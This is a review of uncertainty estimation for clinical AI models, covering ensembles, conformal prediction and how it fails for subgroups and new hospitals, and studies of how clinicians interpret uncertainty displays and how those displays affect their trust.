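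In *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of 500 separate networks to predict which of 7,664 men with prostate cancer would die of it within 13 years. The ensemble was very well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.011, but its predictions were more accurate for the men about whom the networks disagreed most. A doctor who took disagreement as a measure of uncertainty would expect the reverse.

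Blattmann and colleagues think this happens because of how networks learn. They measured disagreement in log-odds, a scale on which the step from 99% to 99.6% is as large as the one from 50% to 72%. Training hardly penalises a network for predicting 99% instead of 99.6%, so the ensemble's members scatter widely near the extremes. Networks that all predict a man will almost certainly survive can therefore appear to disagree. The researchers say that measuring disagreement in probabilities instead does not solve the problem. On artificial data, where they controlled the noise and the number of examples, the ensemble's supposed model uncertainty followed the noise much more closely than the lack of examples.

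A different design did better. Its final layer assigns more uncertainty to a new patient the more that patient differs from the training patients. This model was as accurate and as well calibrated as the ensemble, and its predictions did get worse as its estimated model uncertainty rose. All of the models would have passed the same calibration check, so good calibration across a population does not show that a model can identify the patients for whom it has too little training data.

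The division in the table of four networks is therefore only approximate. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language model agents, concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. It cites experiments in which measures of data uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as measures of model uncertainty did. A doctor may see the warning "the model has seen too few patients like this" when the actual problem is a noisy record.

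### Conformal prediction

*QUTCC* (2025), a paper on image reconstruction, points out that neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout guarantees how often its predictions are right. Conformal prediction does, but it gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one diagnosis with a percentage. The set contains the true diagnosis at a rate the developer chooses in advance, such as 90%. For numerical forecasts, conformal prediction gives a range.

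Suppose a dermatology model has finished training and the developer has 99 further patients with confirmed diagnoses. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each of the 99 patients, take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from one. A patient with melanoma to whom the model gave a 70% probability of melanoma scores 0.30. High scores mean that the model did badly.
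2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. The position comes from the formula (number of patients + 1) × target rate, rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. Suppose that the 90th smallest score is 0.82. A diagnosis stays in the set if its own score is no higher than that, so its probability must be at least 0.18.
4. Apply this cut-off to each new patient. If the model gives melanoma 0.55, naevus (a harmless mole) 0.30 and keratosis (a scaly growth) 0.15, the set is melanoma and naevus.

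The rule works when the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, because the new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in any of those places it is no higher than the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated or make no sense. A poor model still reaches 90%, but with larger sets.

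A very good model can produce an empty set. If the 90th smallest score were 0.40, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.60, and the patient above would get no diagnosis. Someone has to decide what the software shows in that case.

In tests where the new patients resemble the old ones, the overall rate stays close to its target. In Jebeli and colleagues' study, sets with a 90% target contained the right answer for 86% to 95% of photographs, depending on the disease and the method, and even the badly calibrated networks came close to the target.

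### An average over patients

The 90% guarantee is an average over everyone who receives a set. It does not mean that a particular patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis, or that the sets for each type of patient contain it 90% of the time. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, illustrate this with an imaginary clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Sets that contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients still satisfy the guarantee. In their test on seven skin conditions, the sets met the overall target, but they exceeded it for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and missed it for the six others, including melanoma.

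Error rates can differ even more between outcomes. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in hospital from the first-day records of 106,488 intensive care patients. With one of its models and a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Because fewer than 11% of patients died, the procedure could be wrong about most of the deaths and still come close to its target. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by four raised the 16.1% to 59.3%, and dividing them by four lowered it to 2.4%. The overall rate hardly changed in either case, so a hospital that monitored only that rate would not have detected the difference.

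You et al. corrected this by setting separate cut-offs for each outcome and level of predicted risk. The prediction sets then included death for 90.8% of the patients who died. But for 63.7% of all patients, the set contained both "will survive" and "will die", which doesn't help a doctor judge which is more likely.

Yes-or-no questions are generally awkward for conformal prediction. A set with both answers always contains the true one, so all the errors fall on the other patients. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90%. The software could give 80% of patients a correct single answer, 10% a wrong single answer and 10% both answers. Or it could give 90% of patients both answers and the remaining 10% a wrong single answer, so that every definite statement on the screen was false. The guarantee permits either. (Whether clinicians can make use of such sets is a question for user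 studies.)

Giving each group its own cut-off can remedy unequal groups, but small groups may not have enough patients for this. A group needs at least 9 patients with known outcomes before the rule produces a usable cut-off for a 90% target, and at least 19 for a 95% target. If a group has only four, the largest available cut-off is the highest of their scores, and a fifth patient has only an 80% chance of falling within it.

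*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts brain and memory measurements in people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. It compares a single cut-off for everyone with separate cut-offs for each group, at a target of 95% coverage.

| Patient group | One cut-off for everyone | Separate cut-offs | Their combined repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
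| More severe dementia | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

The single cut-off worked for carriers of the gene but not well enough for patients with more severe dementia, whose forecasts more often had large errors. Using a separate cut-off for each group gave worse results for both, because there were too few patients to set them reliably. The fix combined errors from several rounds of training to get more cases per group, and kept each group's ranges at least as wide as those from the single cut-off. The resulting ranges were a third to a half wider. Each group contributed at most 45 visits to the test, so the percentages are rough.

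Across two patient cohorts, a standard conformal method missed its coverage target for the highest-risk group in 57 of 68 checks. With a single cut-off, the shortfall in coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points for groups that Zhong and colleagues defined by genetic risk or severity of disease, and averaged zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race. Some of the latter groups still had shortfalls: about 5 points for patients aged 80 or over, and up to 9 points for some groups with little education. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports the same pattern in hospital records, where prediction sets met their overall target but missed it in several clinically important groups.

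### New hospitals and unfamiliar diseases

Everything so far assumes that new patients come from the same population as the ones used for calibration. A hospital that buys a model has its own scanners, laboratories and mix of patients. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from three clinics and applied it to slides from two others. The conformal sets met their target at the original clinics but missed it at the new ones. They also missed it at the original clinics when the researchers changed only the proportion of images that showed a tumour. Resetting the cut-off with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but each new hospital would need to collect and label such images before relying on the sets.

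Eniolade's kidney models show how badly uncertainty estimates can fail on a new group of patients. The models came from the Indian hospital, where 62.5% of the patients in the dataset had kidney disease, and he tested them on 97 patients in Boston, of whom 23.7% did. Calibration errors rose from almost zero to between 0.68 and 0.76. Conformal sets that were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients did so for 21% to 25%. One model gave every Boston patient a single answer, so a doctor would have seen no sign of doubt. It was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share with kidney disease, so it had probably labelled all 97 as ill.

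Eniolade meant this as a stress test. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing from the Boston data, and he filled them in with typical values from India. No competent hospital would install a model that way. You and colleagues tested a more ordinary case, moving a model from one group of intensive care units to another with the same kinds of records, and the overall rate stayed at 89.5%.

Even so, a good overall rate across hospitals does not guarantee a good rate at each one. You et al. tried separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. When they pooled all the test hospitals, this brought the worse-served group 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points closer to the target. When they examined each hospital separately, the average effect ranged from a 0.45-point improvement to a 0.23-point deterioration. For two of the three models, the gain shrank mainly because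 pooling had let shortfalls at some hospitals cancel out surpluses at others. The third model's gain became a deterioration because pooling gives the most weight to hospitals where a group is common, and the separate cut-offs looked better there than across hospitals in general. That deterioration may be due to chance.

Confident errors, wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability, are most dangerous when a patient has a disease that was absent from the training data. The model has to choose among the diseases it was trained on, and its certainty score may not drop. Wang and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates rise in such cases. They trained networks on retinal scans and on images of blood cells, then measured how often an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

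| Unfamiliar images | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans from another collection, known diseases | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Retinal scans from another collection, new diseases | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays shown to the retina model | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bone marrow cells of new types shown to the blood model | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

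The uncertainty estimates from both standard methods, the ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, distinguished chest X-rays from retinal images, an easy distinction for any technician. On unfamiliar retinal diseases, the ensemble did no better than chance, and Monte Carlo dropout did worse, usually assigning them less uncertainty than familiar ones. Both methods did well on the bone marrow cells, but a developer could hardly have predicted where they would succeed.

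The ensemble scored higher than dropout in every row, which fits the claim in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) that ensembles are the stronger method for unfamiliar data. But an ensemble's members can still fail together because, as *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) explains, they all learn from the same training data. If none of the data showed a certain disease, every network may mistake it for the same familiar one, whether the ensemble has five networks or 500.

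Wang and colleagues' own method adds a second network that tries to rebuild the original image from the first network's internal summary of it. If the rebuilt image is poor, especially in the parts that mattered most to the prediction, the original probably differs from the training data. The method did extremely well at flagging retinal scans with new diseases, but those scans also came from a different collection, and it flagged known diseases from that collection almost as readily (0.96 against 0.98). It may have detected a change of scanner more than a new disease. If so, a hospital with a new scanner would get warnings about nearly every patient, including the many the model had diagnosed correctly.

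## How do clinicians react to seeing a model's uncertainty?

Even a sound uncertainty estimate doesn't help if clinicians misread or ignore it. Several research groups have shown clinicians displays of a model's uncertainty and recorded their opinions, in settings including intensive care, mental health screening and brain surgery. These studies did not record the clinicians' decisions.

### Three sketches of one risk curve

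For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital. They asked about a model, not yet in clinical use, that takes heart rate, breathing, oxygen level and blood pressure from the bedside monitor and continuously estimates the probability of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. The researchers drew its output by hand, because people criticise a rough sketch more readily than a finished screen. They made three versions:

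- errorCloud surrounds the risk curve with a plain error band.
- errorBlob varies the size of the marks so that periods of low uncertainty stand out.
- errorFade varies the colour so that periods of high uncertainty stand out.

At first, all five clinicians preferred the plain band because it showed "what the value is and what the error is". Two found the other sketches unintuitive. Nobody trusted the predictions in the colour version, because the changing shades reminded them of a faulty monitor.

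The interviewers then asked how each picture would affect the clinician's plans for the patient. With the plain band, the clinicians mostly discussed the risk score and not its uncertainty. With errorBlob, all five discussed how the score and its uncertainty changed together. Harrigan and colleagues had predicted that clinicians would prefer errorBlob for its visual impact. The picture did draw attention to the uncertainty, but the clinicians did not prefer it.

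Uncertainty had less influence on what the clinicians expected to do. They said that a rise in predicted risk, whether sudden or gradual, would always make them reassess the patient. One explained that "regardless of how much you don't trust the output, you'd still check in" more often. Seeing the uncertainty made them trust an individual score more, but it did not change their trust in the trend or make the information easier to act on. However, the clinicians were predicting their own behaviour away from the bedside. If predicted risk rose for six patients in one shift, a clinician might have to choose between them, and the model's uncertainty could then matter more.

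### Reading violin plots

Kelly and colleagues gave a working prototype to five psychologists from a nine-person team that screens applicants for a free Danish online therapy service. The model uses a patient's questionnaire answers to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia (a fear of one thing, such as heights). It runs the answers through the network 100 times, using Monte Carlo dropout. The 100 probabilities for each treatment appear as a violin plot, a rounded shape that is thickest where most of the runs fall. The position of the shape shows the model's confidence in that treatment, and its spread shows the model uncertainty. Bar charts underneath show which answers count for and against the recommendation.

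The researchers gave the psychologists written definitions of "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they often mixed the two words up. They still read the plots' shapes correctly. One saw that social phobia lay between 20% and 40% and that the model was "a lot more unsure" about it. Another looked for the "big round shape" to find the probability but couldn't decide whether the plot counted as wide. No natural standard exists for what counts as wide, because the spread depends partly on what share of the network's units the developers switch off in each run (5% here). With a higher setting, the same patient would probably have had a wider plot.

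One psychologist avoided the problem by comparing the violin plots for different treatments. If two plots overlapped too much, the psychologist thought the whole team should review the patient, whatever the probabilities were.

Kelly and colleagues describe trust as developing in four stages: the psychologists expected the tool to be useful, made sense of how it worked, judged the risk of relying on it, and decided when they would rely on it. The plots mattered most in the two middle stages. While making sense of the tool, the psychologists referred to them more than to anything else on the screen. One of the four invented patients was a man afraid of bridges whose questionnaire totals were all low, and the psychologists found him hard to assess. One psychologist spotted the phobia from the violin plot, and others found it in the bar charts, which showed that he had answered yes to having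 a phobia.

When judging risk, the psychologists used the plots to separate clear cases from unclear ones. They were willing to send an applicant straight to an interview if the model's uncertainty was low, but one would "maybe spend a little longer" on the case if it wasn't.

It is hard to tell how much of this trust came from the plots, because no one used a version without them and the psychologists' trust also grew as the model kept agreeing with them. One said, "I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both could be wrong. Another adopted the model's recommendation early on when undecided about a patient whom the researchers had designed to fall between depression and social anxiety. In such cases, a clinician who is also unsure may welcome any answer, even though showing the model's uncertainty is supposed to encourage caution.

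The psychologists would rely on the model only within firm limits. They would let it confirm that someone should have an interview, but not reject anyone, because that would restrict access to treatment. They would not let it make a diagnosis. They wanted assurance that it took suicide risk into account, and a measure of how severe the illness was, which it lacked. They also wanted evidence of its accuracy, which the researchers had not shown them.

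All five psychologists objected that the model could not read what applicants wrote in their own words. One said that the scores can point to clear-cut depression, but the text can make the case "a clear rejection". The violin plot for such an applicant could well be narrow, since all 100 runs use the same questionnaires and none uses the text. The plot cannot show this omission, so the psychologists would have to learn of it elsewhere.

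### Certainty against other aids

Surgeons who remove tumours of the pituitary gland usually reach it through the nose with a camera, and they work within millimetres of the carotid arteries. Models can now outline the anatomy on the camera's video. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries about what should accompany such an outline. Each surgeon saw the same still image with five different aids, in random order, and rated each aid from 1 to 5 on five statements. The table gives the average rating and two of its components.

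| Aid | What it shows | Average | "Shows me how accurate the AI is" | "Useful to my goals" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colours for the model's confidence at each point | 4.18 | 4.32 | 3.96 |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.08 | 4.38 | 3.85 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene resembles the training images | 3.80 | 4.11 | 3.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
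| Saliency map | Where the model looks, meaning the regions that most influenced it | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.38 |

The certainty map and the certainty score both did significantly better than the other three aids, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The surgeons also ranked all five aids against the outline alone, and neither the saliency map nor the nearest neighbours did significantly better than it. One surgeon complained that a saliency map shows where the model is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another noticed that it emphasised the obvious landmarks, whereas the danger is in the transitions between structures.

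Surgeons liked that the certainty map could show them which part of an outline to doubt. One pointed to the inner border of the carotid artery, where the model's certainty tends to be low and following the outline too closely is dangerous. But some found the colours cluttered and thought they would obstruct the view during an operation. The percentage was quicker to read, but some disliked having to look away from the camera image to see it. Overall, the surgeons thought numbers were more practical during surgery and maps were better for teaching and review afterwards. Several wanted to combine the two or switch between them.

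The displays were mock-ups. Khan and colleagues made up plausible-looking values, using PowerPoint for the percentages and image-editing software for the colours. The certainty score got the study's highest mark for showing how accurate the AI is, even though no model produced its numbers. A real score would show accuracy only if the model were calibrated, which nobody can judge from a single picture. The researchers warn that respondents may have been satisfied with an aid they had partly misunderstood.

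### Where the uncertainty comes from

In the cardiac unit, the source of the uncertainty mattered more to the clinicians than its size. All five stressed that they needed to know which raw measurements had changed the risk and which had changed the uncertainty. Four gave less weight to a model's output when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had come off the patient or a monitoring period that was too short. All five named missing data as a source of uncertainty, though Harrigan and colleagues had predicted that none would. The clinicians were used to such gaps and already allowed for them in their decisions.

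Knowing the source of the uncertainty can also help clinicians decide what to do next, such as reattaching a sensor. Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not show which measurement is at fault.

Harrigan and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy model has high uncertainty when the clinician does. Clinicians may well come to trust a model because of such agreement, but it is a poor design goal. A model whose uncertainty always matched the clinician's would give no warning when the clinician was confident and wrong.

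*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a prototype that predicts sepsis and suggests laboratory tests that could reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. A patient who has just arrived in the emergency department has few laboratory results, so much of the model's input is missing. SepsisLab fills the gaps with many plausible values, makes a prediction for each, and shows the spread as a grey band around the risk curve. It then estimates how much each missing result would narrow the band on average, and lists the five tests that would narrow it most. The clinician can click on a test to preview its likely effect before ordering it.

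When tested on past patients, the model scored 0.79 at distinguishing those with sepsis from those without when it had no laboratory results, 0.89 with about a tenth of the results, and 0.90 with all of them. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six clinicians who tried the prototype had all ignored their hospital's existing sepsis score, partly because it gave them no next step. All six liked the prototype's test suggestions. "You got it, buddy, I will order those labs," said one. One clinician warned against showing too much information at once. These reactions came from half-hour sessions using ten stored cases.

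The neurosurgeons seem to contradict the intensive care clinicians. The scene similarity score gives some information about the source of the uncertainty, because a low score means that the model has seen few scenes like this one. Yet the surgeons rated it below the two displays that show only how large the uncertainty is. Their comments partly explain why. One objected that the score did not show what was similar or different, and others that a single figure for the whole scene was too general. A surgeon also can't make the anatomy more familiar to the model during an operation, but a certainty map at least marks where to check with another instrument, such as an ultrasound probe that detects the artery.

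The map does not show why the model's certainty is low in a particular patch. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* warns that coloured confidence maps often reflect gaps in the training data or limits of the model, and that doctors may mistake these for real medical complexity. A surgeon might slow down at a patch that any colleague would recognise at once. The more dangerous error is to carry on through a patch that the map wrongly marks as certain, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary certainty scores do not measure how familiar a scene is to the model.

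### What percentage is enough?

Even surgeons who liked the certainty score did not know how to use it. One asked, "Is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to judge each score against the scores around it, so 80% would seem acceptable beside scores in the 60s but not beside scores in the 90s.

No single percentage can be right for every task, because the answer depends on what a mistake costs. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, acting on its answer is worthwhile when:

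- probability of being right > harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + benefit of acting rightly)

Both harm and benefit are measured against not acting. The table applies the rule to one action from each setting. The first and last ratios are invented for illustration. The middle one is calculated from a remark by one of the Danish psychologists, who thought a probability of 70% would be enough if the uncertainty was low.

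| Action | Harm if wrong : benefit if right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check on a child whose predicted risk of cardiac arrest is rising | 1 : 49 | 2% |
| Accept the screening tool's recommendation | 7 : 3 | 70% |
| Drill beside the carotid artery | 99 : 1 | 99% |

Differences in the consequences of a mistake may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The intensive care clinicians would respond to a rising risk however uncertain it was, because an unnecessary visit to the bedside takes a few minutes and a missed arrest can be fatal. The psychologists could accept clear cases and take more time over the rest. For the surgeons, a mistake could be catastrophic, so they needed to know exactly what they could do based on the number.

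The width of an interval doesn't show whether the treatment decision is uncertain. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, a paper on developing risk models, uses the example of statins, which doctors typically consider once a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% is very wide, but the decision is the same at both ends. An interval from 5% to 30% is much narrower but leaves the decision open because it crosses the threshold. If the threshold isn't marked, a clinician could easily worry more about the patient with the wider interval.

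In surgery, it may also be unclear what the percentage refers to. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of a working score in the operating room, where the system ran in six of eight planned operations. When the surgeon pressed a foot pedal, a label such as "Sella: 92%" appeared beside the outline of the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary. This figure is the average of the model's probabilities over all the points it classified as sella, smoothed over time so that it doesn't flicker.

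An average score can hide low confidence in a small but important area. If the model gives 96% to nine tenths of the outlined area and 56% to a strip along the edge, the label still reads 92%, and the edge is where the artery may be. In the first operation, the model wrongly extended the sella outline over a carotid artery. The average also leaves out any area the model missed. In tests before the first operation, the model found only 13.6% of the carotid area in the images, and the surgeon would have learned nothing about the rest from a high score for the part it found. The team retrained the model between operations and introduced the system as a training aid, not as a basis for surgical decisions. They describe the score as a sign of the model's confidence, not a direct measure of accuracy, and leave its effect on trust and reliance to later studies.

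### Why the preferred display may not prompt more thought

The intensive care clinicians liked the plain band because they could read the risk from the line and the error from the band. That separation also makes it easy to read the line and ignore the band. Harrigan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which people tended to discount uncertainty when a chart emphasised the average. The errorBlob sketch probably made the value harder to read on its own, which would explain why some clinicians found it unintuitive and why all of them discussed the uncertainty.

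The psychologists liked the violin plots and also used them to talk about uncertainty, which suggests that clinicians don't always have to choose between a display they like and one that helps them consider uncertainty. A violin plot has no separate line for the prediction, so a reader looking for the probability also has to look at the spread. But the interviewers had explained uncertainty beforehand and asked whether the model seemed "very sure" or "not very sure", so the plots may be only part of the reason the psychologists discussed it. The surgeons' ratings can't resolve this, because their survey mainly compared certainty with other kinds of information and did not record whether any display changed how they thought about the operation.

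Designers often have little evidence to help them choose between a display that clinicians trust and one that helps them judge risk accurately. The SepsisLab team chose a band partly because earlier research had found that people place high trust in such intervals. They acknowledged that other formats produce more accurate judgments of risk, but reasoned that clinicians would use the curve to compare risks, not to read exact values. An older experiment gives some reason not to choose a display by its appeal. *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions* (Elting, Martin and colleagues, 1999) found that 34 physicians judged trial results correctly most often with a display that none of them preferred.

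Discussing uncertainty in an interview does not show that clinicians would make better decisions at the bedside. The clinicians in the cardiac study were talking to an interviewer, with time to think, about a picture they had never seen before. After a month of seeing the same screen on every round, they might pay errorBlob no more attention than the plain band.

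## Does showing uncertainty raise trust and adoption?

Experiments on this question disagree. In one, a map of the model's uncertainty raised physicians' trust, and in another, low confidence percentages reduced it.

### More trust in the same outlines

Spinal tuberculosis destroys vertebrae. Surgeons plan operations using MRI scans, but the edge of the infection is often blurred. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline the infected area and used Monte Carlo dropout to produce a coloured map showing where the outline was uncertain. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, 15 with the outline alone and 15 with the map added.

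| | Outline only | Outline and map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, all physicians (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Trust, residents | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Trust, attending physicians | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Trust, associate chief physicians | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time (seconds) | 45.2 | 38.6 |

Duan and colleagues report trust only overall and by seniority, so readers can't tell whether the extra trust went to the better outlines. Their data could show this, because they picked ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. The average would rise by 0.6 points if physicians trusted every outline 0.6 points more, including the poor ones, which should worry a hospital. It would also rise by 0.6 if they trusted the ten poor outlines 0.5 points less and the other twenty 1.15 points more, which is the pattern a hospital would want.

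Physicians rated the outlines 0.3 points higher when the map was shown, although the map doesn't change the outline. The map may simply have made the whole system look more competent. The difference could also be due to chance, because each physician saw different scans with and without the map. Duan and colleagues balanced the two conditions for lesion position, lesion size and hospital, but they don't mention balancing them for outline quality.

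The shorter review time is equally ambiguous. The physicians may have skipped only the parts that the model got right, which would be safe, or they may also have skipped over its mistakes. They only rated the outlines and did not correct them, so there is no count of missed errors.

The uncertainty map contained useful information. The model misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of scans with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest. The map also flagged the region the model got wrong in four of five obvious failures. But about one in ten outlines still fell short of the researchers' standard when the scan's average uncertainty was below their alarm threshold. The map raised trust most among residents, who are probably also the least able to notice errors it doesn't flag. Duan and colleagues treat the difference by seniority as a hypothesis for later studies because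 they had only three physicians in each grade.

### Trust in a confident or an unsure answer

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did separate confident answers from unsure ones. They asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images without help and ten with only a model's suggested diagnosis. In three further rounds of ten, they also saw the model's probability for each diagnosis, and later the tumour's location. The model was right about 81% of the time. After each suggestion, the clinicians rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the AI system and how far they agreed with it. The table gives the change from the round with only the suggested diagnosis.

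| Model's confidence | Trust | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| 90% or higher | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Trust rose by a tenth of a point after high confidence, and that rise may be due to chance, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says high confidence "substantially increased trust". There is better evidence that trust fell after low confidence, though that change was also small.

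If these estimates are right, showing confidence lowers average trust once more than about 39% of the answers have a confidence below 90%. A well-calibrated model for a difficult task would therefore lose trust by showing its confidence, while an overconfident model that showed 95% beside every answer would gain some. A developer who chose between displays by their average trust ratings could choose the worse one.

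The percentages may not have caused all of the change. Images with uncertain predictions were probably harder, and clinicians may have distrusted some of the model's suggestions for those images because the suggestions looked wrong. Every clinician also completed the rounds in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the ratings.

Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence made the clinicians 1.5 percentage points less accurate, which they attribute to overreliance. The numbers look wrong, however. In their table, this drop is statistically significant (p = 0.020), but a drop of 8.7 points after low confidence is not (p = 0.675). Both estimates come from the same analysis and should be about equally precise, as they are for trust and agreement. They would be if either the two p-values or the two drops were swapped in the table. The larger drop would then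 be the significant one, but it is unclear whether it belongs to high or low confidence. The finding that clinicians took longer over low-confidence answers does not have this problem, and it suggests that some of them did look more carefully.

Other groups have found effects on outcomes other than trust. *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students’ Perspectives* (Toh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and uncertainty estimates in a cancer screening tool with 131 medical students in Singapore and China. The additions made the tool more usable, but the researchers conclude that uncertainty has to come with clinical context. The neurosurgeons who asked whether 75% was enough to drill beside an artery also needed that context.

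*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that expert users became less confident in their own staffing decisions when the screen showed prediction intervals. Many of them misread the display, looking at the peak or trough of the interval instead of its width. Lower confidence would be an improvement if the users had been overconfident, but those who misread the display could have lowered theirs by the right amount only by luck.

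More information about a tool doesn't necessarily change opinions of it. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians about an imaginary tool called MedAssist. The survey randomly assigned each physician a shorter or fuller description of the tool and one of two decisions to consider, whether to prescribe an antidepressant or whether to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. The fuller description made no significant difference to the physicians' confidence in the tool, their trust in it or their view of its effectiveness, although the researchers had expected it to raise confidence. In an earlier study by the same team, a slightly fuller description did make patients more comfortable with such a tool.

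Experience with AI mattered more. Physicians who had used AI or knew it well agreed more strongly, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, that MedAssist had improved the patient's care, but they did not trust it more than other physicians did. Physicians deciding on a prescription trusted it about 0.2 points less than those deciding on a referral. Kim and colleagues varied the description of the tool as a whole, so their result applies more to manuals and labels than to a certainty score for each patient.

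### Why admitting doubt can help or hurt

The largest experiments on uncertainty and trust involve the public and official statistics, not clinicians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated their trust in the number and in the people who produced it. The table pools the four experiments and shows the change in trust, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

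| | Range in numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The ranges slightly reduced trust in the number and barely affected trust in the source. Expressing uncertainty in words reduced both more. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to stop people from taking admitted doubt as a sign of incompetence. They also tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated an article on unemployment. Readers who saw that the rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. Trust in the number fell perhaps slightly,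 and trust in the source did not change.

These averages can hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Distinguishing trust in a number from trust in its source is useful for clinical models too. A doctor who sees "55% certain" should trust that answer less, but may trust the system more because it shows its uncertainty. Rezaeian and colleagues asked "How much do you trust the AI system?" after every image, so doctors could have answered about either the system or the suggestion on the screen.

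The second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, run with members of the public, is discouraging for clinical displays. Halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed people's sense of how uncertain the number was. Readers reacted more to the presence of uncertainty than to its size, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. A clinician who reacted the same way would trust every prediction a little less and still not know which ones to check. But clinicians see many patients and can compare one display with another, as a Danish psychologist did with the violin plots.

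*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that in some, trust collapsed after users saw the AI make an error, even though it was performing as well as anyone should have expected. Such errors are unavoidable. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 20 independent answers at 90% confidence has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one wrong.

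Showing uncertainty might reduce the trust a model loses when it makes a mistake. A nurse who sees a wrong answer marked "60%" has been warned that it could be wrong. Without the number, the nurse may conclude that the tool is useless. But an error marked "95%" could damage trust more than an unmarked one. This is a plausible argument for calibration, but testing it would require following users through a series of right and wrong answers.

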